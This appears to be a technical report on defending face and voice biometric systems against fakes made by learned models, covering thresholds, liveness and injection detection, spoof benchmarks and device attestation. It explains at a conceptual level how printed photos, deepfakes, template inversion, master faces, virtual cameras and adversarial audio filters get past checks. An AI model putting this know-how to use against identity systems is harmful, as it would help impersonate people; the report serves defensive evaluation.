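# Defending biometric systems against inputs made by learned models: input anomaly detection and multi-factor authentication

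## How a biometric check decides, and where a false input can enter

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from their bodies or behaviour, such as a face, fingerprint, iris, voice or way of typing. People use it to unlock phones, banks and government offices use it to check remote customers, and some airports and office buildings use it to open doors.

Learned models have made biometric inputs easier to fake. A model can rebuild a face from the data a system stores about it, invent a face that matches many people, or imitate one person's face or voice from recordings. Input anomaly detection checks for signs that a sample is false or arrived by the wrong route. Multi-factor authentication requires further proof of identity, such as a registered phone, so a matching face alone is not enough. How much either defence helps depends on where the false input enters the system.

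### From camera to decision

A bank might let customers log in to its app by face, with the bank's server doing the comparison. When a customer enrols, the app takes a picture, and a neural network called the feature extractor turns it into a *template*, a list of some hundreds of numbers that the server stores. The network is trained so that two pictures of the same person usually yield similar lists and pictures of different people usually do not.

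At login, the phone's camera (the sensor) takes a new picture. A detector checks it for signs of a fake and can end the login. If the picture passes, the feature extractor computes a fresh template, and the *matcher* compares it with the stored template and gives a similarity score. A score above a fixed *threshold* counts as a match. After a match, the server opens the account or first asks for another proof of identity.

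Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, set out the rule that many current face recognition systems use. The system scales every template to length one. Write x for the fresh template, t for the stored one and τ for the threshold. The score is the inner product

s = x · t = x₁t₁ + x₂t₂ + … + x_d t_d

and the matcher accepts when s > τ. For two vectors of length one, s is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles. In two dimensions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96. (Paik and Hwang mostly write the rule with the cosine distance, 1 − s, which has to stay below a limit. It comes to the same thing.)

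An input matches if its template is close enough to the stored one, regardless of what produced the input or how it looks to a person. Two kinds of attack depend on this. In template inversion, a learned model rebuilds a matching face from a stolen template. Master faces are artificial faces made to match as many people as possible.

### Moving the threshold

A matcher has two error rates at a given threshold τ. The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. The *false non-match rate* (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising τ lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

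Paik and Hwang's measurements on ElasticFace, an open-source face recognition model, illustrate the trade-off. They used MS1MV3, a large collection of faces, to set a threshold for each of three target false match rates, then tested the model on standard sets of face pairs. LFW holds ordinary photographs from the web, AgeDB-30 pairs pictures taken decades apart, and CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

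| Threshold τ | Target FMR | FNMR, LFW | FNMR, AgeDB-30 | FNMR, CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1818 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.2313 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.2857 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 8.3% |

These thresholds can be low because two directions picked at random in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so even a cosine of 0.23, or an angle of about 77 degrees, is unusual.

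If a login scores 0.25, the matcher accepts it at the first two thresholds and rejects it at the third. That score could come from the customer holding the phone at an odd angle, whom the third threshold would wrongly lock out, or from a stranger, whom the first two would wrongly let in. Going from the top row to the bottom one cuts false matches a hundredfold. It barely increases false rejections for ordinary photographs, but more than triples them when one picture is a profile.

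An FMR also depends on the people it was measured on. At the threshold Paik and Hwang had set for 1 false match in 1,000, ArcFace, another open model, accepted 0.8% of the impostor pairs in AgeDB-30, eight times the target.

A buyer can learn little about a face matcher from an accuracy figure alone. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) criticises a popular measure, the area under the curve that plots correct matches against false ones, because it averages over every false match rate (FMR) from 0 to 1, and almost all of that range is useless in practice. In its comparison, an older face model, FaceNet, beat ArcFace on the full area, but ArcFace recognised more genuine pairs at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. Even studies that report results at fixed FMRs often leave out the strictest ones. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), for example, goes no lower than 1 in 1,000.

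That is ten times looser than the rule for US government services. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), require an FMR of 1 in 10,000 or better at login, in every demographic group and with one fixed threshold for everybody. They recommend an FNMR below 5%. On the profile pairs above, ElasticFace did not meet both targets at any of the three thresholds. At 0.2313 its FNMR was 4.7%, but it accepted 0.057% of the impostor pairs, nearly six times the FMR limit. At 0.2857 it accepted no impostor pairs but rejected 8.3% of the genuine pairs.

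More important for this report, the FMR describes only a *zero-effort impostor*, someone who presents their own face without trying to imitate the target. Such a person's chance of success is roughly the FMR times the number of attempts. Paik and Hwang checked this by trying random faces against ElasticFace at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. With five tries per target, the expected success rate was 0.05%, and the measured rate on LFW was 0.054%. The calculation does not cover an attacker who chooses or manufactures the face, and NIST gives this as its first reason for allowing biometrics only a limited role.

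### Why a face is not a password

A face measurement varies with light, angle and age, so the system can't require an exact match, as a password check does. It has to tolerate some difference, and any tolerance admits some wrong people.

Biometric traits are also not secret. Anyone can photograph a face, fingerprints stay on the things people touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris. A customer can replace a leaked password but not a face. Template protection partly remedies this by storing a transformed template that the operator can cancel and reissue from the same face, but NIST notes that few such products are available. NIST concludes that a biometric may count at login only together with a physical authenticator (something the user has), and that the user must always have a non-biometric alternative.

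BIO-key, a vendor of biometric products, disputed the secrecy argument, telling NIST that biometrics rely on integrity. A face is an unchanging fact about a person, so what matters is whether the sample really came from that person. On this view, cancellable templates are unnecessary if operators encrypt the data properly. The point about integrity seems right, but it makes security depend entirely on the capture. If anyone may know what the customer looks like, the system has to establish that a live customer stood before a real sensor, and a good fake attacks that check. Encryption makes cancellable templates unnecessary only as long as nobody breaks it or steals the keys.

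### The same comparison in different settings

The bank login uses *one-to-one verification*, in which the customer claims an account and the matcher compares one template with one other. A door that admits any employee uses *one-to-many identification*, which compares each visitor with everyone enrolled. An attacker there does not need to resemble a particular employee, so the chance of a false match rises with the number of people enrolled. With N people enrolled and an FMR of ρ per comparison, Paik and Hwang estimate the chance that a stranger matches somebody as 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, treating the comparisons as independent. At ρ = 1 in 10,000, that is about 10% for 1,000 employees and 63% for 10,000.

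The volume on identity proofing in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allows one-to-many searches to find duplicate accounts if at most 1 search in 1,000 gives a false positive. Because the chance of a false positive grows with the number of people enrolled, a matcher with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 would stay within that limit only up to about ten people, so the larger galleries used in practice need far stricter thresholds. NIST also forbids refusing an applicant because of such a search until a person has reviewed the result.

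Where the comparison happens also matters. On many phones the template never leaves the device, and the server receives only a proof that the phone has released a login key after a local face check. An attacker with a false face then also needs the customer's phone or control of its software. When a server does the comparison, one database holds everyone's templates and a false sample can arrive from anywhere. NIST recommends comparison on the device because attacks on a central verifier can affect more people. If the server does the comparison, it has to authenticate the sensor or device before the capture and protect its channel to that sensor or device.

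Bringer commented on the draft that this was not fully correct, because some local implementations are much easier to attack and a flaw that lets attackers run code remotely on weak phones would also scale. NIST kept the sentence. The objection is a fair warning about weak phones, but attacking them at scale requires a flaw that many devices share, while attacking a central store requires one breach.

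*Identity proofing* happens before a user's first login, when the new user sends a selfie and the system compares it with the portrait on an identity document. The service has no enrolled template or registered phone for that user yet, so it relies more on the face check than it does at login. NIST sets the same FMR as for login, 1 in 10,000, but a stricter FNMR, 1 in 100. At its 1-in-10,000 threshold, ElasticFace would meet that FNMR on LFW but not on the other two datasets. The demographic rule is slightly looser than at login. A group's error rates may be up to 25% higher than those of the whole population, so an overall FMR of 1 in 10,000 allows 1 in 8,000 for a particular group.

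### Where a false input gets in

Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *Impersonation Attacks on Biometric Recognition Systems*, maps attacks onto the whole chain, from capture through processing and comparison to decision and storage. Several of them need no fake at all. Someone who can overwrite the score or replace the decision module has no use for a false face, and ordinary software security has to deal with that. Four places matter for false or stolen samples:

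- In front of the sensor, an attacker shows or plays something false. Presentation attack detection, often called a liveness check, covers this point.
- Behind the sensor, an attacker swaps in data that the camera never captured. Injection attack detection covers this one.
- At the template store, an attacker reads templates or replaces them. Encryption, access control and template protection apply here, and a detector at the camera does not.
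- In account recovery, an attacker poses as a customer who has lost a phone. The defence consists of rules about what counts as proof, plus a notice to the real owner.

The standards draw the line between the first two at the capture device. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) covers only attacks that take place there, while the sensor collects the characteristic. A *presentation attack* on a face system therefore requires a physical object. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) gives as examples a printed photograph, a phone replaying a video of the target, and a 3D mask. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024) defines an *injection attack* as one that replaces the captured sample with another before feature extraction.

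A presentation attack requires getting something in front of the lens, while an injection attack requires partial control of the capture device. That control is easy to get when attackers use their own device in an unsupervised session, as in remote proofing. According to ISO/IEC, this is easier on a computer, where software can imitate a webcam, than on a phone, where it usually takes more expertise.

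The same deepfake video can be played on a screen held up to the camera or injected directly into the data stream, so the kind of forgery does not determine the kind of attack. An injected sample need not be synthetic. ISO/IEC's list includes unmodified recordings of the victim as well as deepfakes and fully generated faces. A detector trained to recognize paper texture or screen glare will find neither in an injected file, and an unaltered recording of the right person has no signs of forgery in its content. ISO/IEC therefore distinguishes defences against the *method*, which check whether the input comes from a real camera, from defences against the *instrument*, which check whether the sample is real, and recommends both.

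Standards for detecting injection attacks are less developed than those for presentation attacks, which have an established international series. CEN published the European specification for injection, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), in November 2024. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is a working draft, with publication planned for 2027 according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). American login rules also lag on injection, as NIST requires presentation attack detection for faces but only recommends that the service check the integrity of the sensor.

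An attacker who reads the template store can use the templates for template inversion, but must then present the resulting face to the sensor or inject it behind the sensor. An attacker who can write to the store, or who controls what is submitted at enrolment, can plant a false reference. *Morphing* does this by blending two people's faces into one photograph that matches both. To prevent this, Gomez-Barrero recommends taking passport photographs live at the office, as Norway does and Germany began to do in 2025.

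Account recovery is the least technical of the four and possibly the most awkward. At the middle of NIST's three assurance levels, a customer who has lost the phone can get back in with two recovery codes obtained by different methods, with one code plus another authenticator, or by repeating identity proofing. If the provider has kept a biometric sample or a good copy of the identity document, it may repeat only the step that ties the person to the evidence, which can mean a single face comparison without the phone. An attacker whose fake was useless at login without the phone can try again here and, if it works, register a new phone. NIST requires the account's owner to be notified after every recovery, which helps if the owner reads the notice in time.

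## Detecting fakes from the image or recording itself

Anomaly detection on content looks for signs of forgery in the pixels of a selfie, the frames of a video, or the waveform of a recording. Like a matcher, the detector compares a score to a threshold, but its score estimates whether a living person in front of the sensor produced the sample, regardless of who that person is.

Detecting fake faces mostly means presentation attack detection (PAD), which developers design to catch prints, screens and masks. Deepfake and cloned-speech detectors look for marks that generators leave, so they can work on any file, however it reached the system.

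### Learning the fakes or learning the genuine

Most detectors are classifiers, networks trained on labelled samples to tell genuine inputs from fakes. The network learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may be the dot pattern of one printer or the colour balance of the phone that took the genuine pictures. It may therefore fail to recognise a kind of fake that was not in that data. For example, a detector trained only on prints and screens may accept a silicone mask because the mask has no ink dots or screen glare.

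The alternative is to model genuine inputs alone. The network learns the region that real faces occupy in its feature space, and the detector flags anything far outside it. This can catch attacks nobody anticipated, as long as the fakes differ from real faces in the features the network extracts. But it raises false alarms on genuine people in unusual conditions, such as a new camera model, a dim room or heavy make-up, and it misses any fake that falls inside the genuine region.

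The two approaches can be combined, as Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, do. They argue that real faces look much alike from one dataset to the next while fakes vary enormously, so a detector should measure distance from the genuine. Their network turns a picture into a vector z and keeps one learned vector c, the prototype of a live face. With both scaled to length one and θ the angle between them, the score is

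d = ‖z − c‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

which runs from 0 to 2. Training penalises a live face mainly when d rises above 0.5 (an angle of 29 degrees). It penalises a fake, with five times the weight, mainly when d falls below 1.6 (106 degrees). In use, the detector treats anything too far from the prototype as an attack. Another branch of the network learns to name the type of fake, but the design stops that training signal from changing the shared features, which might otherwise come to depend on the quirks of particular fakes.

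This is still not a model of genuine faces alone, because known fakes determine which directions count as "away" from the prototype. A fake that differs from real faces in some other direction may stay close to the prototype.

### What there is to detect

**Texture** is the oldest signal. Printed photos have paper grain and ink dots. Screens often show glare or an edge, and their pixel grid interferes with the camera's own grid to produce wavy moiré patterns. Good photo-lab prints and sharp displays weaken these signs, and a mask shows none of them except perhaps a visible rim.

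**Depth** distinguishes a face from anything flat. A phone with a depth sensor projects thousands of invisible dots and calculates the shape of the surface from where they land. This check stops ordinary prints and screens, even a screen playing a perfect deepfake. A rigid mask or a 3D-printed head can pass it because it has depth like a real face.

**Skin reflectance** is most useful in near-infrared light, where skin, paper and silicone reflect differently and most phone screens show little or nothing. The FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards and certifies biometric products, notes in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) that showing a face on a mobile display may not work against near-infrared cameras for most device models. Prints are harder to rule out because they can be made from an ordinary photograph, and how they reflect depends partly on the printer. Reflectance is also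 less useful against masks made of skin-like material.

**Pulse** can be measured from several seconds of steady video because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. A printed photo has no pulse, and a mask covers the wearer's. But a replayed video of the victim contains the victim's pulse unless compression has removed it, and a face swap can retain the pulse of the actor in the original footage. Pulse is therefore a weak signal against the fakes that learned models make best.

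**A random prompt** tests whether the sample responds to something the attacker could not know beforehand. The FIDO Alliance's two examples are projecting colours of light onto the face in random order and asking for a phrase the user has not been told in advance. Either one defeats an ordinary recording. A live deepfake can get round the phrase because the attacker says it while software redraws the face. A voice synthesiser can also speak any phrase. Coloured light is harder to fake because the right colour has to fall on the right parts of the face at the right moment. FIDO claims only that such prompts make attacks more difficult and may stop the less sophisticated ones.

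**Generator traces** are regularities that image and speech models leave in their output and that genuine footage lacks. A new generator may leave different traces, and compression or re-recording can blur the old ones. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues at Amazon (2024) argue that the basic flaw of detectors that judge a single image is that they look only for artefacts and do not verify that the person is present. They would use such detectors only for low-value transactions on a trusted device. For anything more valuable they recommend active sensing, in which the device uses its own sensors to probe the scene.

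### Phones and printed photographs

A printed photo, the simplest fake on this list, still fools most of the phones that consumer organisations test. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports results from the British consumer organisation Which? up to March 2026. Its laboratory had tested 208 phones since October 2022, and a printed photo of the owner fooled 133 of them, or 64%. The failure rate was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, which shows no steady improvement. Which? chose the models, so these figures are not market shares.

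Phones that sense depth did much better. Speight describes Apple's Face ID and the 3D systems on Honor's Pro models as much harder to trick. Phones can also resist a photo without sensing depth. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 use an ordinary flat image with better machine learning, and they reach the highest of Android's security classes, which is enough for payments. Samsung's Galaxy S26 series also passed, after the S25 series had failed. So even a phone with a single camera can be made to reject a printed photo, though many makers have not yet done this.

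According to TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026), the Dutch Consumers' Association found that a photo unlocked 92 (69%) of the 133 phones it had tested since June 2023 that were still on sale. Three years earlier the figure had been 43%. Price did not reliably predict whether a phone would pass, since an Oppo phone at €1,300 failed.

The makers mainly replied to Which? that face unlock on these phones is for convenience. Android blocks weak face unlock from approving payments, most British banking apps require a fingerprint or PIN instead, and Motorola's phones require the code again after a restart or four idle hours. These measures address the risk of a thief opening the bank app with a photo, but they don't help much with email, which a thief can read on the unlocked phone and use to reset other passwords.

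### How testers count errors

Comparing detectors requires error rates, not just a yes-or-no result on a phone. The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine inputs that it classifies as attacks. Moving the detector's threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, as with the matcher's two error rates.

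ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the international standard on presentation attacks, has testers report the APCER (the share of fakes accepted as genuine) separately for each *species*, meaning fakes made by the same method. An overall average can hide a serious weakness. If a detector stops all of 900 fake prints and misses all of 100 masks, its average error is 10%, but anyone with a mask gets past it. The standard defines the measures and how to report them, and leaves others to set the pass mark.

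Neither rate tells us whether an attack gets in, since a fake that passes the detector must still match. The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) covers the whole system:

IAPAR = (attack attempts that end in acceptance) / (all attack attempts)

Suppose a detector misses 20% of paper masks and the matcher accepts half of those. The APCER is then 20% and the IAPAR 10%. The system looks safer than its detector because the masks are poor likenesses. The gap between the two rates shrinks when a learned model has shaped the fake to match, because the matcher then accepts nearly everything the detector misses.

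FIDO sets pass marks for the IAPAR. A laboratory picks fourteen species, six from the easiest level of attack and eight from the middle one, and makes a fake of each of 15 enrolled people for every species. It presents each fake ten times, for 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in all. The vendor must keep the matching threshold it uses for its claimed false accept rate, so it cannot tighten the matcher just for the attack test.

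| FIDO certificate | Limit per species | Limit over all species |
|---|---|---|
| Login component, BioLevel 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | none |
| Login component, BioLevel 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | none |
| Face check for remote identity proofing | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

These limits are loose compared with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. At 7%, an attacker with five independent tries, the most that FIDO allows in a remote face check, would get in about 30% of the time. Tries with the same fake are not independent, so the true rate is probably lower for most fakes and higher for a few. The samples are also small. A product that accepted 10% of some species of fake would still have about a one in ten chance of making no more than 10 errors in 150.

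The choice of species to test matters as much as the limit. The test leaves out FIDO's hardest level, which includes silicone masks, sophisticated deepfakes and advanced voice synthesisers. It can include deepfake videos made with cheap, readily available tools and voices cloned from short recordings, but the laboratory plays these to the sensor, and the test doesn't cover injected input. FIDO expects to move attacks down the levels as knowledge of them spreads. For cloned voices, the line between "readily available" and "sophisticated" was already hard to draw when the document was published in January 2025.

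### When attacks are rare

Error rates are also misleading when attacks are rare. If 100 of a bank's 1,000,000 logins are attacks, a detector that misses 5% of attacks and flags 1% of genuine logins will catch 95 attacks but also flag 9,999 genuine logins.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine logins | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

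The detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 genuine logins, so fewer than 1% of its flags are attacks. Catching the other five attacks would barely change that proportion. For half of the flags to be attacks, the BPCER (the share of genuine logins wrongly flagged) would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%, or roughly one in 10,000.

The same detector's flags are correct far more often where attacks are common. If 1 in 100 applications for new accounts were an attack, a million applications would include 10,000 attacks. The detector would catch 9,500 of them and also flag 9,900 honest applicants, so about half of its flags would be correct.

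This is a strong reason not to lock anyone out at login solely because a detector flagged them. A flag can instead trigger a simple step, such as a request for another picture or a different proof of identity. A bank that does this can use a much stricter threshold than one that sends every flag to a call centre.

### Faces from unfamiliar datasets

A detector's error rates depend on how closely the fakes and cameras resemble those in its training data. The usual test of this dependence uses four public collections of genuine faces and attacks. Researchers train on three, test on the fourth, rotate through all four and average the results. They report the *half total error rate* (HTER), the average of the share of fakes accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected.

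*DIME* (2026) reports the best recent average error, 5.43%, with a model that first learns general facial features from large numbers of face images. The strongest specialised detector in its comparison reached 5.72%, while most of the general-purpose image models had errors of 15% to 17%. Ibrahim and colleagues' genuine-centred detector averaged 9.09%. The two teams used different procedures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that learning good facial features matters at least as much as measuring distance from genuine faces.

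An HTER of 5.43% would be very good in research but troublesome in a product. If the two error rates were equal, the bank above would stop about 54,000 genuine customers per million logins and let through about 5 of the 100 attacks.

Detectors make more errors when their training data differs more from the test data. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained only on SynthASpoof, which uses computer-generated faces to avoid the privacy problems of real ones, and then tested on the four real collections. Their average error was 21.41%, the lowest of the methods they compared; guessing would give 50%. An older network trained the same way had an error of 8.90% on one real collection and 39.22% on another, so a buyer could not predict its error on one collection from its error on another.

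Even the standard test is fairly easy. Its four collections all date from before 2018, and their attacks are prints and screen replays, with no deepfakes or faces rebuilt from templates. A low average error on them is evidence that a detector can handle new cameras, rooms and printers, but much weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of attack.

People in the industry disagree about how well detection now works. Allgrove, of the test laboratory Ingenium, told Biometric Update in February 2026 that presentation attack detection (PAD) was "fairly mature at this point and effective these days", and saw injection as the main fear. Slides from the FIDO Alliance (2025) concluded that "PAD is still not a solved problem", for both academic and commercial algorithms. The Pixel and Galaxy S26 results support Allgrove's view for the best products against familiar fakes, but the cross-dataset errors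 support FIDO's view for unfamiliar ones.

### Cloned speech

The main public test for detecting fake voices is ASVspoof, a series of challenges in which organisers publish real and fake speech and research teams compete to tell them apart. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, in which volunteers recorded the genuine speech on their own equipment instead of in a studio. The detector test set has 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake recordings. The fakes come from 16 attacks, none of which appears in the training data.

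Seven of the sixteen attacks are *adversarially altered*, meaning the organisers passed a cloned voice through a filter designed to mislead the defence. The Malafide filter targets the fake detector, and the Malacopula filter targets the speaker matcher. The contributors had also tuned the clones against stand-in detectors and matchers before submitting them.

The usual summary of a detector's accuracy is the *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine speech it rejects.

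| Detector | Reported | EER on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers' two baselines | 2024 | 29.1% and 36.0% |
| Best entry trained only on the challenge's data | 2024 | 8.6% |
| Best entry free to use large pretrained speech models | 2024 | 2.6% |
| Shared encoder for detection and speaker matching | 2026 | 3.6% |
| Four commercial detectors on an academic leaderboard | 2026 | 0.38% to 0.79% |
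| Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M | 2026 | 0.14% |

The two baselines were detectors that had done well in earlier editions. The last two rows come from Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*. They work for the vendor and ran its production model on the complete test set without retraining it. The leaderboard does not show whether it used every recording, so small differences between the commercial figures mean little, but the gap between those figures and the challenge entries of two years earlier is large.

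Averages hide hard cases here too. The shared encoder in the fourth row, from *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), had an error of 0.48% on one modern voice cloner and 7.74% on another, YourTTS. The adversarial filters also worsened results for many systems. Wang, Delgado and colleagues evaluated all 53 teams' entries in *ASVspoof 5* (2026). Among entries trained only on the challenge's data, they found that Malafide substantially raised a weighted measure of errors on an otherwise easier fake. Malacopula did less harm to detectors and more to systems that combined detection with speaker matching. Entries that used pretrained speech models closed much of this gap, and the hardest attack for them was YourTTS with no filter.

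*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) reports that a combined system still had trouble distinguishing some fakes from real speakers. These included six of the seven altered attacks and MaryTTS, an old synthesiser that joins snippets of recorded speech. MaryTTS had also been the hardest attack for the entries limited to the challenge's data, harder than recent cloners. A detector that catches the newest fakes may therefore miss older ones. Spliced real speech plausibly has fewer of the traces that neural generators leave.

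ARCAS detected at least 99.9% of the recordings from 15 of the 16 attacks, including both filters. This is good evidence that it works against those two filters, which their makers did not tune against ARCAS. The result doesn't cover an attacker who can query the detector in use and adjust the fake, as attackers can with some face liveness services. Selvarajan and colleagues themselves say that an audio benchmark does not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts.

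Thresholds caused a different kind of failure. An EER assumes the ideal threshold, which someone can find only by looking at the answers. The organisers also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance. They counted

cost = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

with β about 1.90, which follows from assuming that 5% of recordings are fakes and that accepting one costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine speaker. The matching threshold is −ln 1.90, or about −0.64. The best entry gave scores between 0 and 1, so every recording lay above the threshold and the system accepted every fake. Wang and colleagues show that a simple rescaling of the scores repairs most of this, but a buyer who installed the winner with the planned threshold would have had no protection.

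The challenge's value of β also reflects conditions far from those of a login system. With 100 attacks in a million logins and the same relative costs, β would be about 1,000, and the score would depend almost entirely on false alarms. Even ARCAS, which wrongly flagged 219 of the 138,688 genuine recordings, would stop about 1,580 genuine callers in a million while catching all or nearly all of the 100 fakes.

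Outside the challenge, academic detectors often do little better than chance. Selvarajan and colleagues collect several such results. On deepfakes gathered from social media in 14 languages, eleven detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50%. One architecture's EER was 49.4% or 27.7% depending on its training data. EchoFake, the closest of these tests to a presentation attack on a voice login, uses speech that researchers played through loudspeakers and recorded again. Detectors that had not trained on it had EERs between 38% and 56%. ARCAS more than halved the lowest earlier error wherever there was a published comparison, which is a large gain but a more modest claim than 0.14%.

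Compression can do as much damage as replay. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one speech detector's EER rose from 1.01% on a collection's original recordings to an average of 51.2% after the recordings had gone through codecs. Neural codecs, which compress speech and rebuild it with a network, hurt detectors far more than MP3 or similar formats. This is probably because rebuilding leaves generator-like traces in genuine speech too, so detectors can no longer use those traces to tell genuine speech from fake. ARCAS kept its error at 0.28% on the one neural codec in ASVspoof 5, so the weakness is not inevitable. But a bank that takes calls over many kinds of connection needs to test its detector on all of them.

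### A reconstructed face that does not look like the victim

A system could accept a face rebuilt from a stolen template even though a person comparing it with the victim's photograph might say at once that they show different people. None of these benchmarks measures this problem.

A face template discards most of the information in an image, so many different faces have templates close to the victim's, and an inversion model needs to find only one of them. The model can be trained to produce faces with a high similarity score without being trained to make them look like the victim to a person, so the hair, age or jaw shape may be wrong. A master face is an extreme case, since it cannot look like all the people it matches.

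The detector misses the mismatch because it checks only whether the sample looks like a genuine capture, without comparing it with the victim. It checks genuine customers the same way. A human reviewer could catch an unlike face by comparing it with the photograph on file, but an automated login has no reviewer.

If an attacker holds a rebuilt face up to the camera on a phone, depth, glare and near-infrared light expose the flat screen just as they would expose a stolen photograph. If the attacker instead injects the image as a file, the only signs of forgery are the traces the generator left, and a classifier that wasn't trained on that generator's output may not have learned to recognize them.

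Modelling genuine faces helps only if the reconstructed face falls outside their normal variation, and image generators are trained to produce pictures that resemble real photographs. Some training data, such as SynthASpoof, makes the problem worse. It uses generated faces as the genuine class and prints and replays of them as the attacks, so a detector trained on it learns to spot paper and screens but also to treat a generated face with neither as genuine. To detect an injected reconstruction, it is therefore more useful to check whether a real camera took the picture.

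## Checking that the input came from a real sensor

An injected video can be a genuine recording of the customer, in which case no content detector can help. Suppose a customer makes a selfie video on Monday and a thief submits a copy of it on Tuesday. The two files are identical, so a detector that examines only the file must accept both or reject both.

The two sessions differ in the route the data took, so *injection attack detection* (IAD) collects evidence about the path from the lens to the server, such as how the camera responds to commands, what software the phone is running, or whether the phone moved as a hand-held phone would. In a remote session, the attacker may own the device that supplies this evidence. A check's value therefore depends on which part of the device an attacker has to control to falsify the result.

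### Virtual cameras and emulators

A *virtual camera* is a program that appears in a computer's list of cameras but delivers whatever video its user chooses. Many people use one for legitimate purposes, such as blurring the background of a video call. An *emulator* imitates a whole phone on a computer, so a banking app can run inside it with a simulated camera.

Checking the camera's name is unreliable because attackers can change it. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, studied 2,812 attack sessions and could not identify the program used in 2,078 of them, often because the name was missing or disguised as something like "front" or "back". They tested the camera's behaviour instead.

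Their web page asks the camera for a series of settings, some of them unrealistic, with frame heights from 11 to 10,001 pixels and frame rates from 1 to 200 frames per second. For each request, it records the setting the browser reports, the video's actual setting, and the delay. A physical camera usually takes longer to change settings because it has to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual one only changes a number in software. A virtual camera may also report a change that never happened.

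In two Chrome sessions on Linux, for example, the real camera followed the requests up to a height of 1,001 pixels and took roughly 90 to 210 time units (presumably milliseconds) for four of the six changes. The virtual camera, the widely used program OBS, stayed at 640 × 360 from the fourth request on and never took longer than 1.6 units.

Few cases are that clear, so Kurmankhojayev and colleagues trained ensembles of decision trees on the measurements. They used 30,000 genuine sessions along with the attacks and set aside a fifth of all sessions for testing, about 6,000 genuine sessions and 560 attacks.

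| Attacks let through | Genuine sessions rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row is based on very little data, since 0.1% of 560 attacks is less than one attack. The first row is more reliable but still discouraging. Its false alarm rate of 14.6% means flagging about one genuine user in seven, though Kurmankhojayev and colleagues call this low enough for a first screen that would hardly disturb users. If 1 in 100 applications for new accounts were an attack, a million applications would produce 9,000 correct flags and about 144,500 false ones. They also report noticeably better results with a larger training set, but give no figures, so a commercial version may perform better than the table shows.

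Their measurements reach the server through the browser and the operating system, and the service has to trust both to pass them on unaltered. An attacker who controls either can add a realistic delay to every change of setting. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues argue that this takes more expertise and effort than it is probably worth. That may be true for one attacker targeting one small account, but once someone has written the program, anyone with a copy can use it. Their study also leaves out attacks that need no virtual camera, such as overwriting the video at a later stage or hijacking a customer's session through phishing.

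An app installed on a phone can inspect more of the device than a web page can. It can check for signs of an emulator, such as missing sensors or a battery that never drains, and for traces of *rooting* or *jailbreaking*, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions to gain full control of the phone. These checks have the same weakness as a web page's, because the app gets its information from the operating system, and on a rooted phone the attacker can change what the operating system returns.

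### Statements that the phone's hardware signs

*Device attestation* gets round the operating system by using a protected part of the phone's hardware, which holds a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. Makers differ in the details, and some involve their own servers, but the basic exchange has three steps:

1. The server sends the phone a fresh random number.
2. The protected hardware signs a message that contains this number, the identity of the app, and a record from start-up of whether the phone loaded the manufacturer's own operating system.
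3. The server verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public certificates, checks that the number is the one it sent, and reads the record.

A phone with a replaced operating system fails at the third step because the start-up record shows the replacement, and the new operating system cannot falsify the record without the key. This makes the check much harder to defeat than one the app performs itself.

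The service still has to trust the manufacturer, the protected hardware and the start-up record. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system after the phone has started leaves the record unchanged, so the compromised phone passes the check. Old phones are the most exposed to this attack because they no longer get fixes for known flaws. An attacker who extracts a key from one phone can sign false statements until the manufacturer revokes that key.

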